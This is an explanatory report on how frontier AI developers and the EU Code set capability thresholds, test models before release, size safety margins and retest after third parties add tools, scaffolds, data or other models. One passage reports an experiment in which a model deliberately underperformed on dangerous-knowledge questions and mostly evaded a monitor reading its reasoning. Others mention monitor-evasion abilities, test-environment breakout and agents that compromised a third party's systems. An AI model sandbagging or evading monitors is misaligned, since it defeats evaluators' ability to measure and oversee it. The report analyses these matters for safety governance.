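# Release-time capability thresholds and what third parties later build on AI models

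## What a capability threshold tests and what third parties add later

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, at which the model's developer plans to add safeguards or halt. The companies that build the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, publish these thresholds in frontier safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests it, compares the results with the thresholds and decides the terms of release.

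After the release, third parties, meaning anyone other than the developer, build on the model. They connect it to search engines, laboratory software and company databases, adapt it with their own data and run it alongside other models. Combining a released model with such additions is called composition, and what the combination can do is its composed capability. A combination may succeed at tasks the model failed in its release tests, and the developer will often have had no chance to examine it. The question is how far release-time thresholds can cover these combinations.

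### From threat model to release decision

The "High" level for biological and chemical risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a threshold policy works. The company starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and how an AI model would help them do it. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the High level, OpenAI is concerned that terrorist groups and other non-state actors will carry out more attacks with known biological or chemical agents because a model supplies the expertise they lack.

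The threshold expresses that worry as a property of the model. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not qualify. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if someone can connect it to tools and equipment that complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention.

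OpenAI relies on indirect tests because no developer can give novices a model and wait to see whether they produce a weapon. Domain experts write test questions for five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release of the agent, including questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes. Other tests check whether the model can work directly with tools, for instance to order materials over the internet. The company sets scores in advance for its automated tests that indicate the model may have crossed the threshold. It can commission what it calls deep dives when it wants more evidence. These can be attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators.

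Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges the evidence as a whole. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before external release. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Others limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do, or restricting access to people the company trusts. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could still occur and estimates the remaining risk. The panel then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

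The High threshold therefore sets conditions on release rather than banning it. The Critical threshold is stricter because OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At both levels, OpenAI writes the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the results, with outside help when it considers this warranted and feasible.

### Three company policies and a European code

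OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, the current one, in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code for general-purpose models. The second of that document's three risk tiers repeats the High wording for biological and chemical threats almost unchanged. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the older framework so that its safeguards cover training as well as deployment.

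Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. Of the three companies, Anthropic has moved furthest from tying its assessment to the day of release. It publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model, and adds an extra analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable one.

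Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. The company sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks at lower levels of ability. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has gained abilities that could undermine the original case for accepting the risk.

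The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a different legal footing because it supplements a binding law, the EU AI Act. The Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" but leaves open how, so the European Commission released the Code in July 2025 to fill in the detail. As CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains, signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a signatory which follows the Code complies with the Act. Other companies must prove their compliance another way. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI voiced support, while Meta declined to sign. The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which for now means those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides what risk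 it will accept, so the Code has no equivalent of OpenAI's High level. Signatories must make these choices before the release decision, which makes it harder to loosen the standard for a model they are eager to ship.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the timetable as it stood when the Code appeared. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, were to start a year later, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

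### Four ways to add to a released model

Composition takes four routes, and most real products use more than one.

The most familiar third-party additions are tools and scaffolds. A tool is anything the model can operate by producing text in an agreed format, such as a web search, a program that runs code or a service that accepts orders. A scaffold is the software around the model that plans steps, calls the tools, stores notes between steps and retries after a failure. Without a scaffold, a model that makes one mistake in a twenty-step task usually fails. A scaffold returns the error message to the model as new input so that the work can continue, without changing the model's parameters.

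A third party can also use more computing at run time, by letting the model reason at greater length or by running it many times and keeping the best result. Suppose the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which for fifty attempts is about 92%. The benefit depends heavily on the user being able to recognise a correct answer. A user can check a program with almost no effort by seeing whether it runs or crashes, but in biology the check may be a laboratory experiment lasting weeks, so repeated attempts help a novice far less.

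Third parties can add new data through fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's parameters. Retrieval doesn't change them. Instead, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Either method can supply specialist knowledge that was sparse in the original training data. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which takes away a safeguard without adding capability. OpenAI measures capability separately from safeguards by running its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses.

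The last route is combining the model with other models. A general-purpose model can pass part of a job to a specialised one, such as one that predicts protein structures, and interpret the output for a user who could not have used the specialised model unaided. Several general-purpose models can also divide a task or correct one another's work. Thresholds are least suited to this route, because each model may have passed its own developer's tests.

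### How access decides which routes are open

Third parties can use a model in three ways. They can send requests through the developer's interface to computers the developer controls. They can send requests to a cloud company that hosts the model under contract with the developer and sells access to its own customers. If the model is open-weight, they can download its parameters and run it on whatever machines they have.

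| Route | Developer's interface | Partner's cloud platform | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffolds | Open | Open | Open |
| More computing at run time | Up to the developer's limits and the customer's budget | Up to the platform's limits and the customer's budget | Up to the hardware the user can obtain |
| New data | Retrieval open; fine-tuning only if the developer offers it | Retrieval open; fine-tuning only if the contract allows it and the platform offers it | Both open |
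| Other models | Open | Open | Open |

Third parties can use most routes under every form of access, because adding a tool, a document collection or a second model requires only the first model's ordinary input and output. The form of access matters most for fine-tuning. OpenAI takes this into account by planning to include fine-tuning in its tests if it is going to release the weights, and by treating a decision to enable fine-tuning or publish weights as a possible reason to reassess an existing model.

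The form of access also determines who can monitor a model's use and intervene. A developer that runs the model itself can inspect requests and close an account. When the model runs on a partner's platform, how much of the traffic the developer can see depends on the contract. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither. Someone who steals the weights can use them as freely as if they had been published, which is one reason the High level calls for protection of the weights as well as protection against misuse.

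### The gap between the test and later use

Let C(m, a) be the capability of model m with additions a, measured against one threat. Let a0 be the additions the testers tried before release. The release test estimates C(m, a0), and the developer compares that estimate with a threshold T.

What matters later is the best result that a given actor can get. Write A(i, t) for the set of additions that actor i can obtain at time t. The gap is then:

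gap(i, t) = [highest C(m, a) over all a in A(i, t)] − C(m, a0)

The dangerous case is when C(m, a0) is below T but the highest later value is at or above it. Then, even if the developer ran its tests correctly and reported them honestly, the finding of "not High" is no longer a good guide to what people can do with the model.

The baseline a0 is seldom empty. OpenAI says it tests with the best scaffolds available at the time and the most capable system settings. Google DeepMind adds scaffolding, run-time computing and "other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will likely build with the model. At release, the gap may even be negative for a novice, who has neither the testers' skill nor their non-refusing version of the model. But the gap can grow without any effort by the novice. Once a skilled programmer publishes a good scaffold, it enters the set A(i, t) of everyone who can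 install it. The set can also shrink if the developer withdraws fine-tuning or closes accounts, but neither step restricts a model that users have downloaded.

Testing error is a separate problem. The tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, so even C(m, a0) is an estimate. A better test would improve that estimate, but it still couldn't measure the effect of additions that nobody has built yet. OpenAI concedes this limit, treating any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

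Some thresholds already refer to models combined with tools or equipment. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that someone can connect to laboratory equipment, and its Critical level for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model". In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described what it could do "with the right tools and access". This wording brings such combinations within the policy's scope but leaves the developer to decide which tools and whose access to test.

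There are five main answers to the gap. A developer can test with stronger additions and leave a safety margin below T, so that moderate later gains do not push the model past it. It can set re-evaluation triggers, which are dates or events that require it to measure again. Developers, governments or researchers can monitor the ecosystem to learn which combinations people are building. A developer can place conditions on integration partners, the third parties that build the model into products under a contract or approved access, to restrict what enters A(i, t). Or the assessment can cover something other than the single model, such as the finished system or the company behind it. Existing frameworks combine these answers. Google DeepMind's includes augmented testing and monitoring after release, and Anthropic pairs its periodic reports with an internal review of major contracts such as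 deployment partnerships. The EU Code draws on safety margins, monitoring and repeated assessment. The disagreement is over which of the five to rely on most.

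## Testing for later combinations before release

A developer can shrink the gap before anyone outside the company has the model. If its testers use the best existing tools, remove the model's refusals and leave a margin below the threshold for later improvement, the tests should already cover most of what third parties later build. Most additions use kinds of parts that already exist, which strengthens the argument. For example, a company might connect a model to a search engine, a code runner and its own documents, all kinds of parts that the developer could have assembled in the week of the test. In terms of the gap formula, the developer picks a0 as close as it can to the best additions anyone will have, and uses a margin to cover the rest.

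### Drawing out what a model can do

Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means trying to get as much out of a model as a real user could. The tester first decides which user to imitate. OpenAI, for example, tries to approximate the high end of what the attackers described in its threat model could extract. The tester then tries to remove whatever holds the model's score down.

Refusals are the most obvious reason a test can understate a model's capability, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that can't answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, includes a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that people normally pick up only in a laboratory. OpenAI set the alarm level, which it calls an indicative threshold, at 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers.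 Astra scored 63%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The higher score overstates the model's ability, since it would have got some of those questions wrong, but the error is on the cautious side. For the Critical biological level, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the trained refusals.

Testers then add tools and a scaffold, choose the highest reasoning setting, and allow long runs or repeated attempts. They also fine-tune the model if the developer will publish the weights. ExploitBench is a public test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The test credits the model with every ability it shows in any of five attempts.

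The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code turns these practices into commitments. Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must match the skill of the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios, and they must test the model as it is expected to be used, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes any product the developer is planning or considering, as well as existing products that use similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer that has seen customers connect its last model to laboratory software would therefore have to test the next one with such software, unless it could rule out that use.

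Of all the elicitation rules, this one applies most directly to composition, because it makes past combinations part of the test for the next model. Its weakness is that it covers only integrations the developer knows about, so a developer that pays little attention to what customers build has less to test.

Elicitation also takes time and money. Appendix 3.4 describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and test methods. Under the appendix, testers should also have enough computing for long and parallel runs, engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In practice, testers can still run short of time. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as control over its written reasoning, but did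 not test whether the model actually evades monitors. The institute could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, and limited time reduced the depth of its analysis.

### What the testers gave Astra

The Astra card describes tests of Astra combined with other tools, including other AI models. In one biology test, Astra had to predict which mutations would appear as a bacterial virus and its host evolved together. OpenAI gave it a programming environment, standard software for analysing genetic sequences, and specialised biological models from the ESM, Evo and Boltz families. A research company might build a similar combination of general and specialist models. With these tools, the helpful-only version had an error score of 12.58, where lower is better and the alarm level was 9.40. In a second test, on how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble,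 Astra had web search, Python and data from a protein model. It scored 0.528 against an alarm level of 0.600.

OpenAI's testing went furthest in cybersecurity. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at the highest reasoning setting. Astra had web access, debuggers, disassemblers and the targets' source code, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself as subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

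Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. It had a working browser attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. A tester who had stopped the browser run after a day would have recorded a failure. This supports the case for generous testing and shows how much a finding of "cannot do it" depends on when the tester stops.

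Safety precautions can make a test weaker than the attack it imitates. OpenAI ran another cyber test, ExploitGym, offline and without letting the model install new software, partly to make it harder for the model to break out of the test environment. Agents running ExploitGym had earlier compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, also kept it off the public internet. A real attacker would let the model go online and install software. As models become more dangerous to test, developers will find it harder to contain them while giving them the tools an attacker would.

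### Thresholds that already include tools

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers the model combined with tools. A model qualifies if, as a "tool-augmented model", it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Under this wording, a result still counts if the model needed a tool such as a debugger to get it.

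On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which it paraphrased without the words "tool-augmented". While still uncertain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it still described the evidence as preliminary. It did not state that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, when it also said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards.

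The evidence did not exactly match the definition, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems, because OpenAI's experts had tested only a browser and an operating system. Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to argue for the lower rating, but it chose the higher one. This is consistent with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes treating a threshold as crossed when OpenAI cannot rule out that it has been.

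Astra is the best available example for defenders of release testing. The developer tested the model with tools, found a dangerous capability that depended on them, and acted before release. But these were ordinary tools that any security researcher owns, so the case is good evidence about foreseeable combinations but provides little evidence about unforeseeable ones.

Rating Astra Critical has the further advantage that no later scaffold can make the rating too low, because Critical is the top level. Similarly, if a model is rated High, additions that would have raised it to High no longer matter, because the High safeguards are already in place. The open questions are whether those safeguards work and whether additions could raise the model to Critical.

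The biological Critical level is a harder case, because a model can also reach it through equipment that makes a known or new agent without human intervention. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical after the model fell short on four tests, all of which ask for predictions from biological data. OpenAI treats these tests as stand-ins for the ability to design something new, but a known agent needs no new design. Low scores are therefore reasonable evidence about new threats and much weaker evidence about a model connected to automated equipment. Including such equipment in the definition helps only if the tests cover it too. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it wants to monitor and says it is expanding its assessment to other routes to harm.

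### Arguing that the model cannot do it

A developer that places a model below a threshold is making a simple safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the argument is from inability: the model could not do the dangerous thing even if every safeguard failed. It is attractive because nothing depends on refusals or monitoring. Spelled out, it has four steps:

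1. The attacker cannot cause the harm without a particular ability.
2. The attacker does not have that ability and cannot easily get it elsewhere.
3. The model does not supply it, even with every addition the testers tried.
4. No addition that the attacker can obtain before the next assessment will change this.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a common way to support this argument. In a bottleneck assessment, domain experts name the step at which attackers usually get stuck, such as practical laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model gets a novice past it. This method strengthens the case for release testing because testers don't have to try every tool. If the bottleneck is laboratory skill, a better web search matters little, so testers can concentrate on additions that might replace that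 skill.

The same report lists the ways this can fail. Experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test may still help an attacker in another way. A model that fails with today's tools may pass with later ones. Assessors usually test one model at a time, so they can miss a pair of models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

Anthropic wrote the fourth step into its policy. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025 and preceded the February 2026 rewrite, required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A post-training enhancement is a cheap gain in ability made after the main training, for instance with a scaffold. The company had to map the likely threats, run tests, and show that researchers with realistic resources could not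 get useful results from the model. It also had to make "informal forecasts" of whether "further training and elicitation will improve test results" before the next full round of testing. If it could not show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer is a strength because doubt then leads to more safeguards. But two qualifiers in Anthropic's wording leave out many later combinations. The claim excludes "surprising" advances, and "widely accessible" meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. That definition reasonably describes a small criminal group, but not a pharmaceutical company that connects the model to its private data and automated laboratory, then sells access to the result.

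### How a later scaffold can use up a margin

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, Google DeepMind designed early-warning tests to leave a "safety buffer" before a model reached a critical level, because models could improve between rounds of testing. When it announced the third version, Google DeepMind (2025) still described early-warning tests as the core of its risk assessment. The European Code explicitly makes a safety margin part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people may get around.

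In a made-up example of how a margin works, a developer tests models on ten-step tasks that stand in for parts of an attack. A single error in any step fails the task. Experts judge that a model that passes 55% of the tasks would give attackers serious help, so 55% is the level of concern. The developer sets its alarm ten points lower, at 45%. If a model scores below the alarm, the developer releases it without extra safeguards.

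With the best scaffold available, a new model gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it passes about 35% of the ten-step tasks (0.9^10). That is below both the alarm threshold of 45% and the level of concern of 55%, so the developer releases the model. Six months later, someone publishes a scaffold that catches and repairs half of the model's errors. The same model now gets each step right 95% of the time and passes about 60% of the tasks (0.95^10), five points above the level of concern.

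The margin would have been wide enough for a weaker scaffold. If it had repaired only a fifth of the errors, the pass rate would have risen to 43%. The right place for the alarm therefore depends on how many errors later scaffolds will repair. Call that share r. The highest release score that still keeps the later score below 55% is:

highest safe release score = [1 − (1 − 0.55^(1/10)) / (1 − r)]^10

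| Share of errors that later scaffolds repair (invented) | Highest safe release score |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 45% |
| One half | 29% |
| Three quarters | 7% |

The developer set the alarm threshold at 45%, in effect assuming that nobody would publish a scaffold that repaired more than a quarter of the errors. The release test provided no evidence for or against that assumption.

The benefit of a scaffold also depends on the length of the task. Correcting half the errors raises the success rate on a one-step test from 90% to 95%, but adds 25 points on ten-step tasks. A developer that measures the benefit of scaffolds on short questions will leave too small a safety margin for long projects, where scaffolds help most.

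### Sizing a margin for tools that do not exist

OpenAI concedes that its tests give only a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. This is the most direct objection to relying on the tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI adds that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour its testers did not see. Release testing is still useful, because a lower bound plus a large enough margin gives a usable upper bound. But someone has to decide how large the margin should be, and the Code requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

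A developer can estimate the size of the margin from the difference between its older models' scores at release and the best scores anyone later obtained on the same tests. The Code suggests this approach when it lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things a margin should reflect. The Frontier Model Forum considers such estimates possible for models that improve gradually on their predecessors, but calls for much more experimentation after a large jump in capability. This limits the method when developers need it most, because third parties are also likely to find new uses after a large jump.

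Forecasting has not made up for what tests before release miss. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used calendar months to track the build-up of new techniques because it had no metric for how much they added. Researchers have proposed measures such as compute-equivalent gain, the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement, but these measure past gains and do not yet forecast future ones. Anthropic left headroom in case someone enhanced a stolen or fine-tuned copy of a model in the months after testing, but conceded that estimating such effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

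Studying the model's errors is more promising than guessing at future tools. The Frontier Model Forum separates failures caused by poor prompts or faulty tools, failures that some attackers could overcome some of the time, and failures that reflect a real limit in the model. In the invented example, the developer could have read the transcripts of the failed tasks. If half the errors were badly formatted commands or forgotten steps, the developer should have expected someone to fix them, even without knowing who or how, and set the alarm at 29%. The method works less well for errors that look fundamental, because a later tool may do the difficult step itself, and the model's weakness at that step would then no longer be a safeguard.

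Whatever the method, a wide margin means that safeguards also restrict people with good reasons to use the model. If a developer assumed that later scaffolds would repair three quarters of all errors, it would have to set the alarm at 7%, and almost any useful model would trigger it. Security staff, for example, write trial attacks to check whether a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected organisations fuller access for defensive work. Vetted access of this kind can ease the restrictions on legitimate users, but the developer then has to decide whom to trust.

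Setting a margin also involves assuming that the model did its best in testing. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that the model can underperform deliberately, not that it tends to. But if a model did hold back in its release tests, a margin sized for better scaffolds would not account for the capability it had hidden.

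### Whether misusers lag behind testers

Defenders of release testing reasonably reply to the problem of future tools that the margin only has to cover what dangerous people can build, rather than the best combination anyone will ever build. Those people are usually behind the developer's own staff. The testers have a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the highest settings and colleagues who trained it. When OpenAI searched for ways around Astra's safeguards, its staff could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safety policies, which outsiders can't see. One measured part of that search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. A terrorist group has none of this, and it risks losing its account each time it tries. By the time it catches up with the testers' scaffold, the developer may have replaced the model.

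The reply is plausible for novices using a model through the developer's interface, the group that the High biological threshold concerns. It is still an assumption, though. OpenAI aims its tests at the high end of what attackers could do, and the Code directs developers to match the misusers in their scenarios, but neither practice measures how skilled attackers actually are. The reply is weaker at the Critical level, where the relevant user may be an expert or a well-funded team.

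Combinations are also harder to test for because the person who misuses one may not be the person who built it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that techniques often improve quickly after a release, as many more people start to experiment. Most of them are legitimate developers, and some will have data, equipment or specialist knowledge that the model developer's testers lacked. If one of them builds a product that guides a beginner through difficult laboratory work, a misuser only needs to become a customer. The testers would then have to outperform the best product builder in the world, rather than just the misuser, and there is much less reason to expect that they will.

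How much a lag helps also depends on how long the model stays in use. If misusers are a year behind the testers, a developer who withdraws a hosted model after ten months does so before they catch up. The lag helps much less with a model whose weights can be downloaded, because people can still combine it with whatever tools exist five years later.

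## Re-evaluating a model when something changes

A release test leads to a judgement about a model on one date, combined with the additions that existed then. The argument from inability also requires that no addition an attacker can obtain before the next assessment will change the result. A developer that retests in six months has to defend that claim only until then, while one that never retests has to defend it for as long as anyone uses the model.

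Retesting also allows a smaller safety margin. In the invented example of the ten-step tasks, suppose that new scaffolds repair a quarter of a model's errors within six months and half within a year. A developer that retests once a year has to set its alarm at 29%, and its safeguards will restrict every model that scores higher. If it retests every six months, it can set the alarm at 45%, because it will measure the first improvement before the second arrives.

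It is harder to say what should trigger a new assessment. The trigger can be a date, a change the developer makes to its own model or product, or an event outside the company, such as a new public scaffold or a customer's integration. Everyone can know a date in advance, and a developer knows about its own changes, but it may never hear of outside events, which include most of what third parties build.

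### Fixed dates

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which gives its risk assessment and its reasons for releasing the model. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report at least every six months for each signatory's most capable models. The update has to reflect a full risk assessment, but the developer may reuse earlier work that still applies.

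The developer does not have to provide a six-monthly update in three cases. The first is that the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, for instance through the tools it can operate) have not changed since the last report. The second is that the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month. The third is that the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

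To use that last exemption, the developer chooses a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. Another model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, and the developer knows of no other difference that would raise the risk. This saves repeated work on small variants of a model. But a new scaffold may improve both models equally, and the comparison would then come out the same even though both had become more dangerous. The exemption also releases the developer from a duty in Measure 3.5 to give independent evaluators free access to the model, which removes one way of finding out that the comparison is out of date.

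Restricting six-monthly updates to the "most capable" models has a similar effect. A developer that replaces its best model every four months may never owe an update on any of them. The older models may still be in use, and people can keep adding new tools to them. Only the Code's other triggers still apply to those models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* weakens the six-monthly duty. Every six months, the company will "determine whether to update" the report on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception does not include the word "materially", and it also requires that propensities and affordances have stayed the same. OpenAI's omission of affordances matters most for composition, because a new tool can change what a model can do in the world without changing its scores on the old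 tests.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all of its publicly deployed models, so they continue to cover an older model until Anthropic withdraws it. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If a scaffold appears just after a coverage date, Anthropic might therefore not publish an analysis of it for about seven months, since that report could come out up to 30 days later and the next one six months after that. Anthropic may include information from after the coverage date but does not guarantee that it will be complete.

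Microsoft's rule is the most direct example of using scheduled retests to account for later additions to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company has committed to retesting its models at least every six months to see how far fine-tuning, new tools and similar additions have raised their abilities. The rule applies even if the model itself has not changed, on the assumption that the tools around it will have improved.

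### Changes the developer makes itself

Rules on a developer's own changes can be strict, because the developer decides when to make those changes. If a signatory to the European Commission's Code deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the change on the market. Measure 1.2 adds lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout the model's life. The developer chooses when to run these tests and has to justify the trigger points, which can be dates, stages of development, or changes in who has access, how much computing the model may use at run time, or what it can do with its surroundings. If the result of a light test is worrying, the developer can widen the assessment or start a full one.

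OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples include fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. Giving a model access to a user's computer would probably count. The framework also covers agentic systems (products in which a model carries out tasks over many steps) if they substantially increase what the most advanced systems can do. Small updates count only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain. When OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already placed below High, it ordinarily asks for no further safety measures unless it has reason to believe the model has become significantly more capable.

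Google DeepMind's current policy calls for repeating the full assessment when a later version of a model gains abilities that could undermine the original case. In the text that Stelling and colleagues examined, the company also said that monitoring after release might lead it to update its safety cases and safeguards "if deemed necessary". That could cover changes outside the company, but the wording commits the company to very little.

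Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most explicit about what can be combined with a model. Meta publishes a preparedness report, its equivalent of a Model Report, when it releases an existing model with changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities. Its examples include "integration of new tools, scaffolding, or workflows", among them tools for biological analysis and running code. The rule applies only to releases by Meta, so it requires nothing when a third party downloads a model and adds the same tools, even if they make the model materially more dangerous.

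California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has the same limit. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Act does not define substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as its framework under the Act, but it gives no separate test of substantial modification. Even a broad test would leave out most composition, because a customer who adds a scaffold does not modify the model's parameters and is not the developer deploying it.

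### Changes made by other people

Measure 7.6 of the Code is the clearest rule on outside changes. A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The European Commission's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances, such as through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (computing at run time), and a material change in its use or "integrations into AI systems". The wording covers these changes regardless of who makes them. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those involving a similar model, as do better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier results.

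The first ground on the list refers to Measure 7.2, which requires the developer to state in advance the reasonably foreseeable conditions that would make its justification fail. In the ten-step example, the developer could state the assumption behind its alarm at 45%, which is that the judgement holds until a public scaffold repairs more than a quarter of the errors on these tasks. Anyone with the tasks and the scaffold could then check whether this had happened, and the developer would find it hard to argue afterwards that the change was immaterial.

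This is a good mechanism for composition, but its value depends on how specific the conditions are. A developer could write only that its judgement would no longer hold if capabilities increased significantly, which adds almost nothing to the general rule. Developers send the full conditions to the AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. An independent programmer who builds the scaffold may therefore not know that it meets a condition a developer has declared.

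OpenAI's public version of the rule is narrower. It repeats the general test, which is whether something has "materially undermined" a justification, and gives three examples: a material change in capability through further post-training, a case where "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk", and a serious incident. Read literally, the second example covers a model that OpenAI builds into Codex, but not a biotechnology company that connects the model to its own laboratory software or a public scaffold that people run on their own computers. The examples also omit additional tools and extra computing at run time, both of which the Code names.

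Other parts of OpenAI's wording fill some of this gap. The phrase "into OpenAI's systems" may limit only "integrations", in which case a customer's new laboratory product could still count as a change in the model's use. The examples are not exhaustive, so the general test still applies. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed, whatever the cause. It presents the document as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the Code, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the Code's broader wording.

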